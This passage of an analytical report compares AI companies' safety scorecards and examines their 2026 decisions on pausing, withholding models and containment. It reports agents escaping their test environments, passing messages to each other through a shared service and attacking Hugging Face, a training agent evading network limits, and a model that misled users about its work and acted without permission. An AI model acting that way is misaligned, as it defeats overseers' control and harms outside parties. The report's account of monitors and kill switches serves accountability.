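SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best version of every commitment from the twelve frameworks. Since companies have already made these commitments, it is harder to argue that stricter promises are impossible. But some of the best commitments came from companies whose models are far from dangerous. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers had the top score. Such a company can easily promise a great deal because it does not expect to reach the thresholds soon.

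The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that followed the best practices already in use would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. Only Anthropic clearly described an executive in charge of these risks, and seven companies did not mention internal audits. Banks have long had both risk executives and internal audits, so AI companies could copy them.

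Other gaps would be harder to close. No company stated how likely a given disaster would have to be before it became unacceptable. xAI's framework mentions more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but a 1% chance of that calls for very different safeguards than a one-in-a-million chance. Companies scored even lower on measures against losing control of a model, with a median of 6%, and they may not know what to promise in this area.

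Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, although companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to give their reasons. In February 2026, too late to affect these scores, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it did explain its reasons at length.

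### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence included company documents, news reports, lawsuits and test results, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the domain scores, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

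Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five scored below 1: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last with 0.33.

The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got more than a D+, and six of the nine failed. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

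The reviewers also noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models in the index. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless version of it, with the model's help and others without it. This comes close to directly measuring the marginal risk that Casado wanted to see before anyone regulated. Companies are best placed to run these trials, so regulators who wait for the evidence depend on companies to produce it.

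### What each scorecard measures

| Company | White House promises, 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Overall grade, 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
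| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

The three assessments measured different things, so scores can be compared only within a column, and OpenAI's fall from 83% to 33% does not mean that it became less safe. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published any evidence of keeping a fairly vague promise. SaferAI compared a company's written rules with those of a nuclear operator, and the Future of Life Institute asked experts for an overall judgement of both promises and behaviour.

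Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column. This agreement is reassuring, but the scorecards are not fully independent. They draw on many of the same company documents, and the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. Its reviewers still assigned their own grades, including a B− for Anthropic's framework.

### Objections to the scores

Critics can say the graders had already made up their minds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI, and that several of its reviewers, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are well known for their warnings. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute's positions, including a company's stance on AI safety laws and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence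 until scientists agree it is safe. A company with an extremely careful laboratory could still lose marks for opposing the laws and the prohibition.

A single severe reviewer would make little difference. If one of a domain's four reviewers raised a company's grade from a D to a B, the company's overall score would rise by only 0.08, much less than the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. But averaging does not correct for a view that most of the panel shares, and outsiders cannot check for one because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The other two scorecards help somewhat, because they were published with reasons for each score. Their authors also do not all take the same side in the debate over AI policy. Rishi Bommasani, who wrote the White House study with three others, later co-wrote the paper on resilience that rejects a focus on slowing AI down.

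SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then ranked that framework third.

Mistral had a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights because their customers decide which safety controls to add. The objection is partly fair, since a company that releases its weights cannot stop people from retraining the model to remove its safeguards, which is one of the things the index counts. But Mistral had also promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and it could have done so while still releasing its weights.

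#### Disclosure and conduct

A more serious problem is that the scorers mostly see what companies choose to publish. Suppose one company has an excellent programme for catching employees who steal model weights but keeps it secret, while another describes such a programme on its website but neglects it. Only the second company would get the point on Wang and colleagues' scorecard. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and publishing details of their security can help thieves.

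Wang and colleagues reply that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without much danger. They add that the commitments were supposed to earn the public's trust, which is difficult if the public cannot check them. A score of zero means there is no public evidence of security, not that the company has none.

The error can also make a company look better than it is. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. SaferAI was grading documents, so it scored the commitment anyway. The Future of Life Institute tried harder to look at behaviour. Its reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though the company had a reasonable whistleblowing policy. But the institute still had to assume that companies' official reports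 were true.

#### Weights and rankings

Every overall score also depends on how its parts are weighted. Wang and colleagues weighted all 30 indicators equally, which put Google ahead of Microsoft, 77% to 73%. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead puts Microsoft ahead, 74% to 72%.

SaferAI's ranking of Meta just above Google DeepMind is equally fragile. SaferAI gave equal weight to risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Doubling the weight on treatment, which covers safeguards, would put Google DeepMind ahead, with about 22% to Meta's 21%.

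Large gaps between companies' scores are more reliable than small ones. Anthropic scored higher than Cohere on all four parts of SaferAI's assessment, so no choice of weights for those parts could reverse their order. This is a good test for any similar ranking, and differences of a few points usually fail it.

### From scores to actual risk

A company with a high score can still pose more risk than one with a low score, because some companies' models are more dangerous than others. Suppose company A's model would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year without safeguards, and its safeguards cut that risk by 60%, to 0.8%. Company B's much weaker model would have a 0.1% chance, and its safeguards cut that by only 10%, to 0.09%. A deserves the better grade for safety practices, but it is still about nine times as dangerous as B. Cohere's score of 8% is therefore less worrying than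 it looks, and Anthropic's 34% is more worrying.

Nobody has shown that companies with higher scores cause less harm. AI researchers don't yet have an equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions reports, though new state rules on reporting incidents may provide one. Researchers would then have to compare companies with similarly capable models and account for some companies finding more problems because they look harder.

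Until then, the scores are most useful for finding specific gaps and noticing when a company weakens a promise. They may also change how companies behave. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies. He is not a neutral judge, and his evidence was that more than half of the companies had answered the survey. A company can also improve its grade by writing better documents.

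The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is awkward for the index because its reviewers had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in a report published that same month. One incident cannot prove the ranking wrong, and OpenAI's grade was only a C+. A better warning than the grade was the report's observation that outside testing of OpenAI's model had finished only after a period of broad use within the company, and that the risks of such internal use remained largely unexamined.

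## What companies did when safety became costly

The scorecards mostly grade companies on what they write. How a company acts when keeping a safety promise would delay a model or lose it customers is a more direct test of self-governance. Anthropic and OpenAI faced several such choices in 2026, and nearly all of their decisions have both a flattering and an unflattering explanation.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

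Anthropic published the industry's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Under the policy, a model that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons needed "AI Safety Level 3" protection, which includes filters on the model's inputs and outputs. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and release.

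Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and Williams and Freund describe how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version on, it could do so if a less careful rival was at or near one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

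Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards could not keep risk acceptable, with the exception for rivals | No promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Set out for two levels beyond current models | Set out for the next level only |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
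| Threshold for AI that does AI research | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Fits two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Existing level 3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it could not tell whether its models had crossed some of the thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, though more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which government had moved slowly. Finally, it said that some of the safeguards it might eventually need were beyond any one company, citing a RAND report that calls the highest standard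 of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Competition between companies was behind all this. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while its rivals carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a halt.

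Anthropic's models were already close to one of the thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a much higher one. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it. In the company's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which included much of the analysis that crossing the old threshold would have required.

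#### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for threats from insiders, whether people or AI systems. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why it went ahead with its models, including some that only its own staff use. If the decision rests partly on how much danger rivals' models already pose, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

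The outside review is weaker than it sounds, because it is required only when a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields, and because Anthropic has blacked out a significant part of the report. None of its models met that threshold in February, though the company said it was running trial reviews.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. Their main worry is that a pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps moved governments to act, but that a report admitting unacceptable risk and announcing a release anyway will not. They also fear that other companies will copy the retreat but not publish such reports. They argue that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so, which weakens this objection.

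They still think Anthropic chose the best of three poor options. It could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that each new model added little risk, even when that was false.

That is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't help the case for self-governance. Anthropic invented the pause promise and then concluded that it could not sustain one alone, as we would expect from the race between companies A and B. Nobody will learn whether it would have paused, because it dropped the promise before it had to choose. It could also have kept some less demanding promises. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum budget for the safety goals, or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain level.

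That month Anthropic also held to its contract limits in the dispute with the Pentagon, so it was not simply giving way to commercial pressure. But limiting what one customer may do costs much less than halting development.

#### Later versions

Anthropic has revised the policy three times since, according to its change log. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the research threshold refers to doubling the pace of progress in AI itself, not the productivity of researchers, and stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review and approve the reviewers. This is the most useful revision, because Anthropic's managers no longer have the only say over whether anyone checks their work. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and adjusted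 how the company reports on individual models between its regular reports.

Anthropic had also loosened its rules earlier, according to the same log. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic announced these changes and each was small, but each relaxed a rule at about the time the rule began to constrain the company.

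### Withholding Mythos

Weeks after dropping the pause promise, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos because the model was good at hacking. The company gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a while.

Anthropic's policy did not require this. Earlier versions had listed hacking only as an ability to keep under assessment, and version 3.0 left it out, as Williams and Freund noticed. Anthropic did more than it had promised, which is evidence that its caution is at least partly sincere. But it could have decided the other way without breaking any commitment.

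Anthropic also benefited from limiting access. The banks and software firms that got early access are valuable customers, and withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity for the next one. The restraint was also brief, since Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public version, by early June. By then officials had blocked a wider release of Mythos, so Anthropic's later caution was not entirely voluntary.

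### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with "High" abilities, and also during development for models with "Critical" ones. A model's hacking ability is Critical if it can invent and carry out attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still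 on hold.

These steps were expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, so a company that spends $1 billion running such models would pay about $200 million more. The framework also worked as intended, because a possible Critical rating led to a slowdown before anyone outside the company had demanded one for Astra.

The delay was short, however. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave the model a Critical rating, its first, and by 11 September Astra was on sale. OpenAI itself had decided, within five weeks, that its safeguards were good enough. A shortage of computing power also gave the company a reason to go slowly, but it came after the August pause and so cannot explain it. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that demand for Astra had left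 OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Training and customers may compete for the same chips, and a company that needs those chips elsewhere gives up less by pausing training.

#### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in training again got past its network restrictions. While working on a task that involved searching, it used a gap in the network's settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives OpenAI's timeline. The monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours.

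In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. About a month later, according to its own timeline, the company exceeded that limit by more than an hour and a half. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The public learned of the pause around 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI dates the pause from the day of the escape, though a sceptic would find the timing of the announcement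 convenient. Stopping work on all of its best models is a stronger response than repairing one setting.

#### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was worse in two respects. It sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it continued without permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

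This is the clearest case of a company giving up a nearly finished product for safety. It is less useful as a test of self-governance, because an agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have harmed the customers who paid for it. A harder test would be whether a company would withhold a model that served its customers well and endangered only other people.

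#### The controls OpenAI described in November

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the company now handles a model from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment with no internet access | Containment and monitoring |
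| Use by OpenAI's staff | The internet, internal messages and the company's source code | Tests of the model's behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | The same, with investigations of suspicious users; outside testing for the most capable models |

The research stage has changed most. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it puts several barriers between a model in training and the internet. It also has its strongest models keep trying to break through those barriers. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central control room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's program has no off switch.

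The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. If most of the delay in September came from a faulty switch, the new system should fix it. It will help much less if people spent the time deciding what to do.

OpenAI also polices these controls itself. It would like each large training run to have a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet a binding rule.

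### Agents that left their test environments

The attack on Hugging Face began during a safety test in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that the test would reveal their full ability. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Agents that were supposed to be separate had used a shared internal service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

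This could happen without OpenAI breaking its framework. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release, and the framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models. OpenAI had not yet declared any model Critical. It mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. These judgements, which the company had made in private, were wrong.

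eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic has the highest grades of any developer for its safety practices, so good grades evidently do not prevent this kind of failure.

OpenAI acted better afterwards. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help investigate, let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, publish their own findings, and called the attack a "warning shot". It deserves some credit for letting outside critics examine what happened. But some information came from outside the company. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. Federal agencies said they had found no sign that the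 agents obtained private information.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". An investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

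The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the three said he had carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they warned that colleagues might now be afraid to disagree openly.

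Both accounts could be largely true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI has good reasons for such rules, since details of an unreleased model could help a thief or a competitor. Without the messages, outsiders cannot judge whether the breach was serious or the punishment fair.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably ask a lawyer before telling METR about a problem. Outside evaluators have few sources of information that management does not write, and employees are one of them. The dismissals came less than a month after Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". California's SB 53 offers limited help because it protects employees who take their concerns to officials or to people inside the company with authority over the problem, but not those who take them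 to METR.

### xAI and Meta

xAI and Meta have fewer broken or abandoned promises on record, partly because they promised less. xAI wrote that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, so it could leave one running and still be keeping its word. Its conduct on firmer commitments is not encouraging, as the missing Grok 4 report and the weakened wording that Stelling and colleagues noticed both suggest. xAI also went to court over Minnesota's ban on nude-image tools, whereas Anthropic's response to a safety problem that spring had been to withhold a product.

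Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop developing any model that reached its highest risk level if the company could not reduce the danger. But a model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so one that matched a competitor's dangerous ability might never qualify.

Ranking companies by their visible lapses would favour those with the vaguest commitments. Anthropic faced months of criticism for abandoning a promise that xAI had never made. State law may make this worse, because SB 53 lets California fine a company for breaking its own framework, and a company that has promised little runs little risk of such a fine.

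### Why these cases are hard to generalise from

This section covers fewer than ten cases, from about ten months, and two companies account for almost all of them. The companies also chose what to disclose. Suppose developers faced 20 hard choices and were careful in half. If they announced nine of the ten careful decisions and the public learned of only three of the others, they would appear to have been careful 75% of the time. The available cases could also make companies look less careful than they were, because journalists pursue an escaped agent more eagerly than a model that a company quietly delayed for a month.

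It is even harder to know why the companies held back. OpenAI's pauses all followed the July attack, which made both the danger more obvious and new laws more likely. By late September, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, Newsom had ordered new safety plans, and lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down. A developer trying to avoid harsh rules would have behaved much like one frightened by its own models. Trump's promise not to go "putting on brakes" reduced the threat of regulation from the White House, but not from Congress or the states.

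Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause promise fits the same explanation. Federal regulation seemed remote at the time, and the company cited that as one of its reasons. The comparison is rough because the two companies differ in many ways, but it gives supporters of self-governance a reason to keep up the threat of legislation.

The pauses were also brief. OpenAI's two training halts lasted 25 days in total, not counting the large run that stayed on hold. A company can stop for 25 days and keep its competitive position. Anthropic's old promise could have required it to stop for as long as the safeguards took, while everyone else continued, and no developer has yet done that. OpenAI does not seem to want to be the first. Altman talked to his staff in September about coordinating a pause with rivals, and the company has since asked governments to "shift incentives" so that the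 leading developers can slow down together.
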